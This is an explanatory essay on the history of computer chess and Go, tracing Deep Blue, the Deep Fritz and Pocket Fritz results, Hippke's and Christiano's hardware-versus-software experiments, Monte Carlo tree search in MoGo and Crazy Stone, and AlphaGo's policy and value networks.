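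Individual mistakes also had a large effect on the result. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that later analysis showed to be a draw, missed at least one win in the fourth, and lost the sixth in 19 moves after an opening mistake. If he had drawn the second game, the match would have ended 3 to 3, and if he had also won the fourth, he would have won the match 3.5 to 2.5. Deep Blue's performance rating would then have been around 2755 instead of 2875, even though it would have played the same moves up to Kasparov's mistakes in those two games.

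The match showed that a computer could beat the world champion under tournament conditions, but not that Deep Blue was the better player. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to use his chances. They also doubted that the result would carry over to other top grandmasters, such as the former champion Anatoly Karpov, whose positional style might have caused the machine more trouble. The 1997 version played no other games, and it was not quite the same program throughout the match because the team adjusted the weights of its positional features between games.

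A smaller version, Deep Blue Jr., gives some additional evidence. It ran on one processor with 24 chips and examined 20 to 30 million positions per second. It scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s, and Hsu put its strength at 2700 or more. The full machine examined about five times as many positions per second, which should add around 170 points at 242 points per tenfold increase in speed. Added to 2700, that gives a rating of about 2870, close to the rating implied by the match result and to the 2850 that Regan derived from the quality of Deep Blue's moves. A rating near Kasparov's is therefore a reasonable working figure, though the estimate from Deep Blue Jr. relies on informal games and on an average rate of improvement taken from other programs.

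## World-champion chess on ordinary computers and phones

Deep Blue needed a supercomputer and 480 special-purpose chips to play at about Kasparov's level. Within ten years, commercial programs had drawn with and then beaten a later world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on computers that a small company could afford. In 2009 a program running on a phone won a tournament that included grandmasters, finishing three points ahead. These programs still used handcrafted evaluation functions but examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue.

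| Year | Program | Hardware | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 30 processors, 480 chess chips | 126 million | 3.5–2.5 against Kasparov |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz 7 | eight 900 MHz processors | 3.5 million | 4–4 against Kramnik |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz 10 | two dual-core processors | 8 to 9.5 million | 4–2 against Kramnik |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4 | 528 MHz phone | under 20,000 | 9.5 out of 10, opponents averaging 2427 |

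### The Kramnik matches

The first match took place in Bahrain in October 2002. Deep Fritz, the multiprocessor version of a program sold by the German company ChessBase, ran on a Compaq computer with 4 GB of memory. Estimates of its speed differ. The organisers advertised six million positions per second. Lejeune (2020) asked for better evidence on a programmers' forum, in *Which CPUs was used against Kramnik in 2002 ?*, and another member found a German magazine from 2002 that gave 3.5 million, a speed that had disappointed the program's operator. A third member estimated from benchmarks that it reached 2.4 million at most. Larry Kaufman, who later worked on the rival program Komodo, said in the same discussion that he remembered only four of the eight processors making any difference.

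Kramnik won two of the first three games against Deep Fritz and led 3–1 at half-time, then lost two in a row. Kohlmeyer (2022) recalls in *20 years ago* that the computer broke down during the fourth game and came back after 15 minutes with one working processor. Deep Fritz was a pawn down but still drew. Kramnik was rated 2807, so the 4–4 result gives Deep Fritz a performance rating of 2807, with a 95% interval of about ±185 points.

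Kramnik could practise against the program before the match, which Kasparov could not do in 1997. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, ChessBase had to freeze the program's code several months beforehand and give Kramnik that exact version. The result may therefore understate how well Deep Fritz would have done against an equally strong player who had never seen it. Kasparov's two matches in 2003 also ended level, 3–3 against Deep Junior and 2–2 against a version of Fritz on four 2.8 GHz processors.

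Kramnik played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in 2006. The Chess Programming Wiki gives the program's speed as about eight million positions per second. Friedel (2022), in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, reproduces a photograph of its screen during the second game, which shows a speed of 9.46 million. After 28 seconds the program had searched 18 plies deep, and up to 53 along selected lines. Deep Blue averaged 12.2 plies in three minutes at more than ten times the speed, though the two programs may count depth differently.

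Deep Fritz won two games and drew four. In the second game, Kramnik had a drawn position and overlooked a mate in one move. Against his rating of 2750, the 4–2 score corresponds to a performance rating of about 2870. If he had drawn the second game, the program would still have won the match 3.5 to 2.5, with a performance rating of about 2810. Kramnik had again received the program months in advance, and during the games he could watch its screen while it followed its opening book. No reigning world champion has played a major match against a computer since.

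### Phones and single-board computers

Pocket Fritz 4 ran the HIARCS 13 chess engine on an HTC Touch HD, a phone with a 528 MHz processor. In August 2009 it won nine games and drew one at the Mercosur Cup in Buenos Aires, one of the few tournaments that still admitted computers. La Nación's *Pocket Fritz 4 imbatible para los humanos* confirms the final standings, in which the two runners-up had 6.5 points. The program is usually said to have searched fewer than 20,000 positions per second, about 6,000 times fewer than Deep Blue averaged against Kasparov, but neither the engine's makers nor ChessBase gave a speed in their reports.

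HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* advertises a performance rating of 2938, higher than Kasparov's best rating. The arithmetic is correct, but the opposition was much weaker than Kasparov's. The ten opponents were rated between 2342 and 2522, and only three were grandmasters. At a score of 95%, the performance rating also depends heavily on a single result. One more draw in place of a win would have lowered it to about 2810, and a perfect score would have made it infinite. A player rated 2700 would expect around 8.3 points against the same opponents, so 9.5 would have been a good but not astonishing result for such a player. Regan's analysis of the moves gave a rating of 2905, give or take 165. Together, the two results suggest that the program's strength was probably near a world champion's, but they don't determine it to within 100 points.

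Phones soon surpassed this level. The chess journalist Albert Silver (*Komodo 8*, 2014) tested a claim he had heard from two strong players that faster computers accounted for all the recent progress in chess engines. He ran Komodo 8, then the top engine, on a 2013 phone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading engine of 2006, on a desktop computer with a quad-core i7 processor. When he timed Komodo on both machines, the desktop was about 50 times as fast, but the phone won four games and drew two.

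The match had only six games, but even at the lower end of the 95% interval, the phone was about 100 Elo points ahead. Eight years of software work had therefore cut the compute needed to play at this level by a factor of more than 50. Silver estimated Komodo's rating on the phone at well over 3000, though he took Deep Shredder's rating of 2770 from an engine list whose ratings only loosely match the human scale.

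Nobody has arranged comparable matches for current phones or single-board computers, because the outcome against a person is no longer in doubt. LinuxLinks ran Stockfish as a speed test on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a credit card, and found it much slower than an inexpensive desktop with an Intel N100 processor. The Pi should still be fast enough for world-champion play. Stockfish 8 examined 127,000 positions per second on a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999. Scaling that up for the Pi's four 2.4 GHz cores gives more than two million positions per second, close to Deep Fritz's speed in 2002, and the software has improved enormously since then. According to the Stockfish 17 announcement, that version needs at most a sixth of the analysis time that version 14 needed for roughly the same quality. The newer versions evaluate positions with a small neural network instead of handcrafted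 rules.

### How the search improved

Until 2020 the leading conventional engines still evaluated positions by adding up handcrafted features, and much of their progress came from searching less of the tree. Null-move pruning, which Deep Blue's developers had decided against, was common in microcomputer programs by the mid-1990s. It tests whether a branch can be skipped by letting one side pass and then searching less deeply. If each ply multiplies the work by six, a search three plies shallower takes 1/216 of the work of the full search. The method fails in positions where passing would be better than any available move. These occur mostly in endgames with few pieces, where programs switch null-move pruning off.

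Late-move reductions spread among chess programs from about 2005. The program sorts the moves in a position by how promising they look, searches the first few to full depth and searches the rest less deeply. It searches one of these later moves again at full depth only if the move turns out better than expected. In a position with 35 moves, where each extra ply triples the work, the program might search four moves fully and the other 31 two plies less deeply, with a ninth of the work for each. The total is 4 + 31/9, or about 7.4 full searches instead of 35. If three of the later moves have to be searched again, it rises to about 10.4. The saving recurs at every level of the tree, so the program can search much deeper.

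Such reductions are only safe if the good moves are near the front of the list, so move ordering became more important than it had been for plain alpha-beta search. Engines search to one ply, then two, then three, and start each round with the best moves from the previous one. After that they usually try captures, beginning with low-value pieces that can take high-value ones, and then quiet moves that refuted the opponent's play elsewhere in the tree. A program with poor ordering would often reduce good moves, and would then have to search them again or miss them.

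Most changes of this kind are worth only a few Elo points, and earlier programmers could rarely tell whether they had helped. A gain of 3 points raises the expected score from 50% to 50.4%. If 60% of games are drawn, the 95% margin of error shrinks to 3 points only after about 20,000 games. In 2013 Stockfish's developers introduced Fishtest, which uses volunteers' computers to play a proposed version against the current one, first in very fast games and then in somewhat slower ones. The developers keep a change only if the results support it. Hundreds of improvements too small to notice by watching games could now accumulate.

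Programmers disagree about whether the same ideas would have helped on older machines. In *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, a TalkChess forum discussion, one argued that anything that works today in extremely fast games would have worked equally well on hardware 100 times slower, given 100 times as much time. Another replied that nobody designs engines for such fast games or checks which parts to remove when very little compute is available. He said he could now use methods that he had thought needed too much computation in 1995, and that some of them, such as deeper searches of lines where only one move is good, do poorly when time is short.

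### Stockfish 8 and the 1994 computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, published in August 2020, Michael Hippke reported tests from the previous year of how well a modern chess engine plays with little compute. He used Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with handcrafted evaluation, and limited the number of positions it could examine in a game. It played 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and several older engines, which he used to calibrate the ratings. He then used published benchmarks to work out which computers could examine that many positions at tournament speed, expressing their speeds in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

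At the speed of a good modern desktop, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. Its rating fell below 3000 at a few hundred MIPS and below 2850, Kasparov's level, at about 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486, which went on sale in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. By this estimate, an ordinary office computer running Stockfish 8 could have played at the world champion's level three years before Deep Blue's victory. The best engines that existed took slightly more than ten years longer to reach that level on the home computers of their day.

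These games were played on a modern processor with a restricted compute budget, not on a real 486, and the 68 MIPS figure comes from a conversion table. Hippke thought his compute estimates were off by perhaps 20% and certainly by less than 50%. At this point on the curve, a 50% error would change the rating by about 80 points.

The conversion may add a larger error. In benchmarks of Stockfish 9, a modern AMD processor examined 47 positions per second for each MIPS of nominal speed, but a 150 MHz Pentium examined only 20. Hippke's replies to readers do not make clear how much this affects his result. In one he agreed that he had scaled thinking time in proportion to MIPS, but in another he wrote that he had matched machines by positions per second and looked up the MIPS afterwards. If the first description is right and the 486 was as inefficient as the Pentium, Stockfish 8 would have had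 a rating of about 2620 on it.

The rating scale is also a problem, because Hippke's starting point of 3400 comes from CCRL, where engines play only each other. If this list runs 200 points too high compared with human ratings, Stockfish 8 would need a listed rating of 3050 to match Kasparov, and it reached that rating at 273 MIPS, about the speed of that 150 MHz Pentium. If the correction for inefficiency also applied in full, the requirement would rise to around 650 MIPS, or a good home computer of the late 1990s. The claim about the 486 is therefore sensitive to these corrections, but the broader finding that a home computer of that decade was fast enough holds even with both.

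Hippke gave Stockfish 1 GB of memory, while a typical 486 had tens of megabytes at most, but this difference probably matters less than it seems. Stockfish uses the memory mainly for its transposition table, which takes about ten bytes per position. In Hippke's later benchmarks, Stockfish 8 examined about 1,000 positions per second on a 33 MHz 386 and 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium. A 486 would therefore examine at most about a million positions in three minutes, and a 10 MB table could hold them all. Hippke thought that correcting for memory would shift his result by less than a year.

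In July 2021 he repeated the experiment and published the commands and benchmarks so that others could check them. He had Stockfish 8 play a copy with half as much time, then had that copy play one with a quarter, and so on. The numbers differed from those in the first version, but the general shape was the same. On a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common home computer of 1997, the engine's rating was still about 3000. His graph also shows Deep Blue at 2900, but he chose that value somewhat arbitrarily, because Deep Blue had narrowly beaten a player rated 2860. The graph therefore doesn't measure the gap between Deep Blue and Stockfish.

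### Elo per doubling

Hippke's 2020 figures also show how much each doubling of compute adds to playing strength. The table compares them with results from a similar experiment with Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2012 and 2013. The two budget columns use different units, so budgets in the same row are not equal amounts of compute.

| Stockfish 8, doubled to (MIPS) | Gain in Elo | Houdini 3, doubled to (positions per move) | Gain in Elo |
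|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 309 | 4,000 | 303 |
| 17 | 251 | 8,000 | 280 |
| 34 | 201 | 16,000 | 237 |
| 68 | 160 | 32,000 | 208 |
| 137 | 124 | 64,000 | 179 |
| 273 | 96 | 128,000 | 156 |
| 546 | 74 | 256,000 | 136 |
| 1,092 | 56 | 512,000 | 134 |
| 2,184 | 44 | 1,024,000 | 115 |
| 4,369 | 35 | 2,048,000 | 93 |
| 8,738 | 30 | 4,096,000 | 79 |

Both engines gain about 300 points from the first doubling and much less from the last. Above 8,738 MIPS, Stockfish 8 still gains around 30 points per doubling. In the 2021 experiment, going from 45 to 90 seconds per game added only 14 points. That match had 100 games, so if 80% of them were drawn, the margin of error was about 30 points either way.

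The gains shrink at different rates for different engines. Over these eleven doublings, Houdini gains 1,920 points and Stockfish 1,380. The difference may arise partly because the first row may not represent the same amount of compute for both engines. Stockfish may also play relatively well with very little compute, which would leave it less to gain. Hippke concluded only that the curve depends on the engine.

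Thompson and colleagues found that historical programs gained an average of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, or 73 per doubling. Stockfish 8 gains 73 points per doubling only at around 500 MIPS. Gaining 100 points takes about 1.6 times as much compute at the level of the 486, but about ten times as much on a modern desktop. Converting Elo into compute with one average rate can therefore give results that are off by a large factor on slow or fast hardware.

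### Testing in both directions

In July 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing answer. He wanted to separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better only because its design suits bigger computers. He proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one, each among the best of its time. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its day, and the tester finds how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much compute the old engine needs to play as well.

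The first match measures improvement at the task the old engine was designed for. The second also measures any gain from adapting the new engine to large machines. Christiano asked for the memory to match the old computer's and preferred to leave out opening books and endgame tables, because producing them took far more computing than a programmer of the 1990s could have used.

Christiano suggested Fritz as the old engine. It won the 1995 world computer championship on a single 90 MHz Pentium, scoring four points out of five and winning a play-off. Game AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship* lists a Deep Blue prototype half a point behind. Using graphs that Hippke had made for him, Christiano estimated that Stockfish 8 could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the compute Fritz used. Modern hardware would have reduced the cost of winning by a factor of well over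 1,000, so at the 1995 level of play, hardware had contributed much more than software.

The factor of 50 comes from reading a graph and could be too high. Rebel 6, another leading program of the mid-1990s, was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium (roughly 170 MIPS). In the 2020 data, Stockfish 8 reached 2415 at about 15 MIPS, only a 12-fold reduction. This comparison mixes two rating lists, but it suggests that the computing speed needed at this level fell 10- to 50-fold.

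Hippke also tested how much extra compute an older engine needs to match a newer one. Rebel 6 lost 1,000 games in a row, which gave no usable ratio, so he compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. He ran only fast games, of 30 seconds or less. Stockfish 13 already used neural evaluation, so the figure does not describe handcrafted engines alone.

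Hippke also compared this with progress in hardware. A processor available for under $1,000 in 2021 ran Stockfish eight times as fast as one from 2013. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute closed 189 points of the gap between the versions. That is half of the 379-point gap on CCRL's list, or 30% of the 631-point gap in the developers' own tests, which exaggerate the difference. Software accounted for the rest, or 50% to 70% of the progress at this much higher level of play.

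At a steady rate, a 50-fold reduction between 1995 and 2016 means that the compute needed for a fixed level of play halved every 3.7 years, and a 32-fold reduction between 2013 and 2021 means that it halved every 1.6 years. These results come from different engines and periods, and Fishtest may have made Stockfish's progress unusually fast, so they are not the matched pair that Christiano had asked for. A matched pair would probably still give unequal results.

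One reason is that Stockfish 8 gains less from each doubling of compute as its budget grows. If a new engine were exactly 150 points stronger at every budget, Stockfish 8 would need twice the compute to match it near 68 MIPS, where a doubling adds about 150 points. Near 8,738 MIPS, where a doubling adds about 30 points, it would need five doublings, or 32 times the compute. The new engine would therefore save a larger factor of compute at the higher budget, even though nothing in this example was adapted to large computers.

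Real engines have also adapted to their hardware. Most programs from before about 1996 could not use several processors, or used them badly, so they would leave much of a modern machine's power idle. Newer engines have large transposition tables and search techniques that help only at depths older computers rarely reached. Their developers also tune them on modern hardware and have little reason to make them play well on a 486. Christiano points out in his post that the first match therefore understates what programmers could have achieved on old hardware, because they stopped working on it.

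An amateur experiment seems to have come closest to the original conditions. Petersen (2021), in *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament*, played Stockfish 12 on an emulated 90 MHz Motorola processor against the software of a Mephisto, a dedicated chess computer once sold for home use. Another forum member objected that the emulator probably did not reproduce the real chip's timing and recommended a program that tries to. A fair test on period hardware would need accurate timing, the right amount of memory and an engine tuned for such a slow machine.

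## Go programs before deep learning

Alpha-beta search with handcrafted evaluation eventually let phones play chess at world-champion level, but in Go it never got beyond the level of a middling amateur. Go players measure strength in ranks. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, the weakest, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan, the strongest. For each rank between two players, the weaker one gets a handicap stone, an extra stone placed on the board before the game begins. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, and a professional 1 dan is roughly as strong as an amateur 7 dan.

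*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) puts the strongest programs from before 2006, such as The Many Faces of Go, at 6 kyu on KGS, an online Go server. That is 12 stones below the weakest professionals. Plaat puts GNU Go, a free program of the same kind, at around 10 kyu.

### Why handcrafted programs stalled

To estimate territory, a Go program first had to work out which groups of stones would survive. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) describes how The Many Faces of Go ran small alpha-beta searches on individual groups, then used the results to evaluate positions in a search of the whole board. Plaat explains that these evaluations were so slow that programs could consider only a few moves in each position, and they missed too many good ones. To help programs pick those few moves,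 programmers entered thousands of patterns by hand, sometimes with years of work by expert players.

Gelly, Hoock and colleagues observed in *The Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Planning* (2008) that many programs built on expert knowledge play about equally well when given twice the compute.

Go programs improved slowly. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) tracks their results in the Ing Challenge, a contest in which the year's best program played strong teenagers for a prize. Until the contest ended in 2000, the handicap that programs needed fell by slightly less than one stone a year on average, though in one year it dropped from 17 stones to 13. Players who knew a program's weaknesses could beat it at much larger handicaps. *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, 2010) reports that in 1998 the computer Go researcher Martin Müller beat The Many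 Faces of Go after giving it 29 stones, a handicap too large to make sense between people.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program, Gobble, that had no evaluation function. It played many random games from the current position to the end and preferred the moves that had won most often. Gobble played at about 25 kyu, and according to the slides of Coulom, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, nobody took it seriously. In 2006 Rémi Coulom's own program, Crazy Stone, combined such games with a search tree that grew as the results came in. The method repeats four steps:

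1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree, taking the one with the highest score each time, until it leaves the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds the new position to the tree.
3. Playout: it plays quickly from there to the end of the game, choosing moves largely at random for both sides, and counts who has won.
4. Backing up: it goes back along the path and updates the number of visits and wins recorded for each position.

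After thousands of repetitions, the program plays the move it has tried most often. This is safer than playing the move with the highest win rate, which may come from a few lucky playouts.

The score used for selection has to balance two aims. The program should spend most of its playouts on good moves, but a good move may have lost its first few playouts by chance. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the best-known solution in 2006, under the name UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

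score = *w*/*n* + *C* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of playouts that began with the move, *w* is the number of those playouts won by the player to move, *N* is the total number of playouts from the position, and *C* is a constant that the programmer tunes. The first term is the move's win rate, and the second is a bonus that shrinks as the program tries the move more often.

Suppose *C* is 1 and the program has run 110 playouts from a position with two possible moves. Move A has won 60 of its 100 playouts, and move B has won 4 of its 10.

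- A scores 0.60 + √(4.70/100) = 0.82.
- B scores 0.40 + √(4.70/10) = 1.09.

The program therefore tries B next, although B has a lower win rate. If B loses the next six playouts, its score falls to 0.25 + √(4.75/16) = 0.80 and the program returns to A. If B wins them, the program keeps giving it playouts until its win rate is well established.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that with unlimited playouts this procedure finds the best move, just as a complete minimax search would. But it can take an extremely long time, and practical programs changed the procedure considerably. MoGo, which Sylvain Gelly and others developed in France, used playouts that were only partly random. If the last move in a playout threatened to capture stones, MoGo saved them where possible. Otherwise it looked for a sensible reply next to the last move, then for a capture, and chose at random only if it found neither.

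Gelly and Silver also measured how much two changes to the tree search improved play on the small 9 × 9 board. One, called RAVE, credits a move with the results of all playouts in which the player made it at any later point, which quickly gives the program a rough estimate for every move. The other gives each new position a starting estimate learned from self-play. With 3,000 playouts per move, MoGo won 24% of its games against GNU Go without these changes and 69% with them, a difference of about 340 Elo points. Increasing the playouts to 10,000 raised the improved version's win rate to 82%, a gain of only about 125 points. At that rate, the original version would have needed about 27 times as many playouts to reach 69%.

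### From Crazy Stone to Zen

Crazy Stone won the 9 × 9 tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad but came sixth on the full 19 × 19 board, according to the Game AI Forum. A year later, after its developer, Coulom, had added patterns learned from expert games, it ran on a single node of Grid5000, a French research network.

Go programs improved too quickly on the small board for faster hardware to be the explanation. On a server where programs play each other, GNU Go and The Many Faces of Go were rated about 1800 in 2006, and MoGo reached about 2500 in 2007. Grace cites tests in which doubling the compute added around 100 Elo points. At that rate, a 700-point gain would take seven doublings, or 128 times the compute, which is far more than computers improved in a year.

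On the full board, MoGo reached 2 kyu on KGS in 2007. Zen, a Japanese program that added more detailed Go knowledge to the same search, became the first to hold a dan rank there. By 2011 it had reached 4 dan, nine ranks above the best programs of the previous generation and within the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. The Many Faces of Go rose from 6 kyu to 2 dan after its developer rebuilt it around Monte Carlo tree search but kept its old patterns. These ranks do not show how much of the improvement came from the method, because programs on KGS may run on any computer, and Grace notes that they tended to run on more impressive hardware for important competitions.

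Professionals also began to play the programs in public. Rimmel and colleagues and Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues report the following games on the full board:

| Year | Program | Professional opponent | Handicap | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 stones | won |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 8 stones | won |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 7 stones | won |
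| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 stones | won |
| 2009 | MoGo | a 1-dan professional | 6 stones | won |
| 2009 | leading programs at a conference in Korea | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 stones | no wins |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 6 stones | won |

MoGo ran on 800 processors of Huygens, the Dutch national supercomputer, when it beat Zhou, who had won a major international title two years earlier. A few months later, none of the leading programs could beat him with the same handicap, so MoGo's single win probably overstated its strength. Fuego, an open-source program from the University of Alberta, beat a 6-dan amateur with a four-stone handicap, which is consistent with a strength of about 2 dan.

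The programs did much better on the 9 × 9 board, where games are short and the game tree is far smaller. MoGo beat the professional Guo Juan in a fast game in 2007, and Fuego beat Zhou in 2009, in both cases without a handicap.

### Returns to playouts and processors

Early measurements made it seem that more compute could close the remaining gap. Gelly, Hoock and colleagues found that MoGo won about 63% of its 9 × 9 games against a copy of itself with half the thinking time. That is worth 92 Elo points, and they described the method as "fully scalable". Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested this over a much wider range. They played MoGo against a copy with half as many playouts per move:

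| Playouts per move | Score, 9 × 9 | Gain in Elo | Score, 19 × 19 | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full board, the gain from doubling the number of playouts fell by more than three quarters between 16,000 and 256,000 playouts. Programs on good hardware were already working in the upper part of this range. In 2007, with ten minutes per game, MoGo ran about 300,000 playouts per move in the opening on the small board. Like Stockfish's results against its own older versions, the measured gains probably overstate the benefit against other opponents. Bourki and colleagues cite an experiment by Hideki Kato in which a Monte Carlo program's results against GNU Go levelled off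 as the number of playouts increased.

Using more processors brought further losses in efficiency. In a sequential search, each playout depends on the results of all the earlier ones, but playouts that run at the same time cannot use each other's results. If every playout started at once, the search would have no tree and would be the same as Brügmann's original method. Gelly, Hoock and colleagues estimated that four processor cores sharing one tree were worth about three.

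Separate machines have no shared memory, so each needs its own copy of the tree. Suppose that a machine spends a fraction *α* of its time recording results, and that each of *N* machines must also record the results of all the others. Even if messages cost nothing, the speed-up is

*N* / ((1 − *α*) + *αN*)

which can never exceed 1/*α*. For MoGo *α* was about 0.05, so no number of machines could make it more than 20 times as fast, and 43 machines would give a factor of about 14. The opposite approach, in which the machines search separately and combine their results only at the end, was even worse. With 43 machines, MoGo won 59% of its games against a single machine, less than it would have gained from doubling the thinking time on one machine.

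*A New Method for Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016) describes a similar result for another Go program, in which four to eight threads working on one tree beat 64 processor cores that each built a separate tree.

MoGo's developers compromised by having the machines average their statistics for the most important positions a few times per second. Bourki and colleagues found that 32 machines connected in this way scored 95% against one machine on the full board and 76% on the small one. Against 16 machines, they scored 63% and 52%. The 52% has a margin of error of three percentage points, so going from 16 to 32 machines may not have helped on the small board. Sharing the work among machines was quite efficient on the full board, and Bourki and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the playouts themselves.

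### Fights that playouts misjudge

In a capturing race, two groups surround each other and each can survive only by capturing the other. Players work out the winner by counting liberties, the empty points next to each group that the opponent must fill to capture it. The side with more liberties usually wins a simple race, and a beginner can learn to count them. Random playouts don't include this count, and Rimmel and colleagues report that they may give each side about a 50% chance of winning the race even when one has clearly won.

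A simplified example shows why more playouts do not correct this. Black has five liberties and White has three, so Black wins the race with correct play. If each playout move in the race is equally likely to fill a liberty of either group, Black fills White's three liberties before losing all five of its own with probability 99/128, or 77%. The program's estimate might be anywhere from 69% to 85% after 100 playouts, and will be very close to 77% after a million, but the correct answer is 100%. Only the tree can correct the error, by searching the race move by move, and it has a great many lines to examine because both players can interrupt the race with moves elsewhere.

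Bourki and colleagues tested MoGo on two races that they considered easy for beginners. In one, Black had to play in the race immediately, and MoGo did so in only 32% of trials with 1,000 playouts. In the other, Black was already two liberties ahead and should have played elsewhere. MoGo made a good move every time with 1,000 playouts but in only 58% of trials with 30,000.

They also gave MoGo a separate program that could solve such races. Making the search favour the solver's recommended moves raised the success rate in the first position to 79%, but in the second it was 51% with 30,000 playouts. Discarding every playout that contradicted the solver reduced the success rate in the second position to zero. The solver could work out who would win the race but not how the race affected the rest of the board, and no version that used it won more than half its games against ordinary MoGo.

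Making the playouts stronger did not reliably help either. The average result is accurate only if the two sides' errors cancel out, so a playout that plays better moves for one side than for the other can weaken the whole program. Stronger playouts also take longer, so the program can run fewer of them in the same time.

### Forecasts and the result in 2016

In 1997, shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut predicted that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go, as quoted by Thompson and colleagues. Monte Carlo tree search made researchers more optimistic. *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, an early comparison of ways to use several processors, suggested that diminishing returns were less of a problem for the new Go programs than for chess programs, and that parallel hardware was therefore a promising way to make the Go programs stronger.

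By 2013 this optimism had faded. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) reported that programs had narrowed the gap considerably but were still far weaker than the best players. According to Plaat, progress on the full board slowed at around 4 to 5 dan despite much effort, and experts expected programs to take at least ten more years to reach the level of top professionals. AlphaGo, which used neural networks to guide the same kind of tree search, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap in 2015, a few months before its match with Lee Sedol.

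A simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than the experts' forecasts. Grace estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. At that rate, a program that could beat Zhou with a seven-stone handicap, as MoGo did in 2009, would play top professionals on even terms in 2016. The extrapolation's accuracy is partly luck, because it starts from a win that no program could repeat a few months later, and because progress was slowing before AlphaGo appeared. The experts had good evidence that more playouts and processors would not be enough, but their forecasts barely allowed for another change of method as large as the one in 2006.

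## AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo overcame the limits of playouts by adding neural networks that chose which moves to search and helped evaluate the resulting positions. The first version ran on a large cluster when it beat Fan Hui in October 2015. Two years later, AlphaGo Zero played far better on a single machine. It had learned only from games against itself, in one of the largest training runs anyone had carried out.

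### A policy network and a value network

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes two networks that process the board much as an image-recognition network processes a picture. The policy network assigns a probability to every legal move, and the value network outputs a single number that estimates who will win.

The policy network picked the human expert's move in 57% of test positions, compared with 44% for the best earlier networks from other groups. It took about 3 milliseconds per position, too slow for playouts that run for hundreds of moves. AlphaGo therefore ran it once for each new position in the search tree and used a much simpler predictor in the playouts. This predictor picked the expert's move 24% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move.

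The value network supplied the evaluation function that Go programs had always lacked. One evaluation was nearly as accurate as a set of playouts in which the strong policy network chose every move, and it took 15,000 times less computation. AlphaGo gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of a fast playout. AlphaGo Zero dropped the playouts and used only the network's estimate.

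### The PUCT rule

In each simulation, AlphaGo moves down the tree by choosing the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average evaluation of the simulations that began with the move, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, and *n* is the number of those simulations. *N* is the total number of simulations from the position, and *c* is a constant that sets how widely the program explores. UCT, the rule in earlier Monte Carlo programs, differs mainly in lacking the factor *P*. Its bonus depends only on how often the program has tried each move, so an untried move has an unlimited bonus and plain UCT must try all 250 or so legal moves at least once.

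Suppose that *c* is 1 and that evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The policy network gives one move a probability of 50%, and every simulation so far has begun with that move, with an average evaluation of 0.2. An untried move starts with *Q* = 0. Its score overtakes the first move's after 12 simulations if its probability is 10%, but only after about 41,000 if its probability is 0.1%. The program can still find a move to which the network gives a very low probability, but it runs almost no simulations of such moves until it has searched the more probable ones in depth.

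A tournament at five seconds per move measured what each component of AlphaGo contributed. All versions ran on one machine with 48 CPUs and up to eight GPUs (graphics processors, which suit neural-network arithmetic).

| Components | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2077 |
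| Playouts only | 1457 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1517 |

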